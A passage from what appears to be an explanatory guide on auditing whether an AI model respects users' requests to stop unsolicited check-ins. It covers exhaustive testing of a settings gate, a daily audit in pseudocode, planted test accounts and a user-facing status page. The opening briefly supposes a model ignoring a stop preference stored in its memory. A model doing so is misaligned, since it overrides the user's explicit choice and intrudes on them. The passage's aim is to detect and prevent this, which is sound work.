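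An account setting is easier to check because its gate has few possible inputs. Six kinds of trigger, five channels and three states of the record (on, off and unreadable) make 90 combinations. A developer can test all of them in seconds before every release, which would catch the renamed label. Nobody can list every conversation that might lead a model to ignore a preference stored as text in its memory, so the main evidence available there comes from sampling.

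Varying the simulated users also helps. They can use different app versions, channels, languages and time zones, and go through upgrades and resets in different orders. A bug that appears only when a reset follows an upgrade will then affect some of them but not others.

### Checks in live use

Tests before release can't cover a channel that another team adds next year. Once the assistant is in use, a daily job can compare every message that went out with the preference in force at the time:

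```
for message in messages_delivered(yesterday):
    if answers_recent_user_message(message):
        continue
    pref = preference_at(message.user, message.sent_at)
    if pref is missing:
        report("no record", message)
    else if message.trigger not in pref.allowed:
        report("violation", message)
```

The list of delivered messages should come from the text carrier, the email provider and the phone notification service, not from the gate's log. The job also needs the history of each preference. If the user allowed check-ins again on 1 August, a check against that day's settings would miss a violation from 31 July.

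The function `answers_recent_user_message` shouldn't rely on the message's label. It should check that the user wrote something shortly before the message and that the assistant hadn't yet answered it. Labels can also be wrong for permitted messages, so someone should regularly read a sample of "flight change" notices and confirm that they mention a flight. Because users' messages are private, the sample can come from test accounts.

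**Test accounts** are ordinary accounts that the company runs in the live product. Only some have a stop request on record, but the company plants events in all of them that could prompt a check-in, such as interviews, quiet weeks and flight changes. The accounts without a request work like the matched group. If they stop getting check-ins, the test has broken or the assistant has changed, and a lack of check-ins on the other accounts is no longer evidence that the preference holds. Fifty accounts with a stop request produce 600 user-months a year, which is too few to prove a low rate of violations. They are mainly useful for catching a shared bug on its first day, and one account on each channel can be enough for that.

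The software should alert an engineer after a single confirmed violation, because the rule allows none and the cause may affect every user. It can also automatically pause check-ins on that channel while still sending flight notices.

A repeated stop request is another warning sign. If a user with a stop request on record writes "I told you to stop messaging me", either a message got past the gate or the record doesn't cover what they meant. The audit can't find the second kind of failure because it checks messages against the incorrect record.

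The user should be able to check as well. *A Life of Its Own* found no code in Miru that shows users the notes in which their refusals end up. A better product would have a page that says something like this:

> **Unsolicited messages:** off since 3 March, at your request
> **Exception:** changes to your booked flight, until it lands
> **Blocked so far:** 14 check-ins, the latest on 2 June
> **Flight last checked:** today at 9:10

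The date lets the user confirm that the June reset didn't replace their choice with a new default. The count of blocked messages shows that the setting has been applied. The time of the last flight check helps the user tell a flight watch that has stopped from a flight that is on schedule, which would otherwise look the same.

The page should list the number and kind of blocked messages but not their text. Someone who told the assistant to stop asking about an interview doesn't want to find questions about it in the settings. For the same reason, the assistant should never notify the user that the page has changed.
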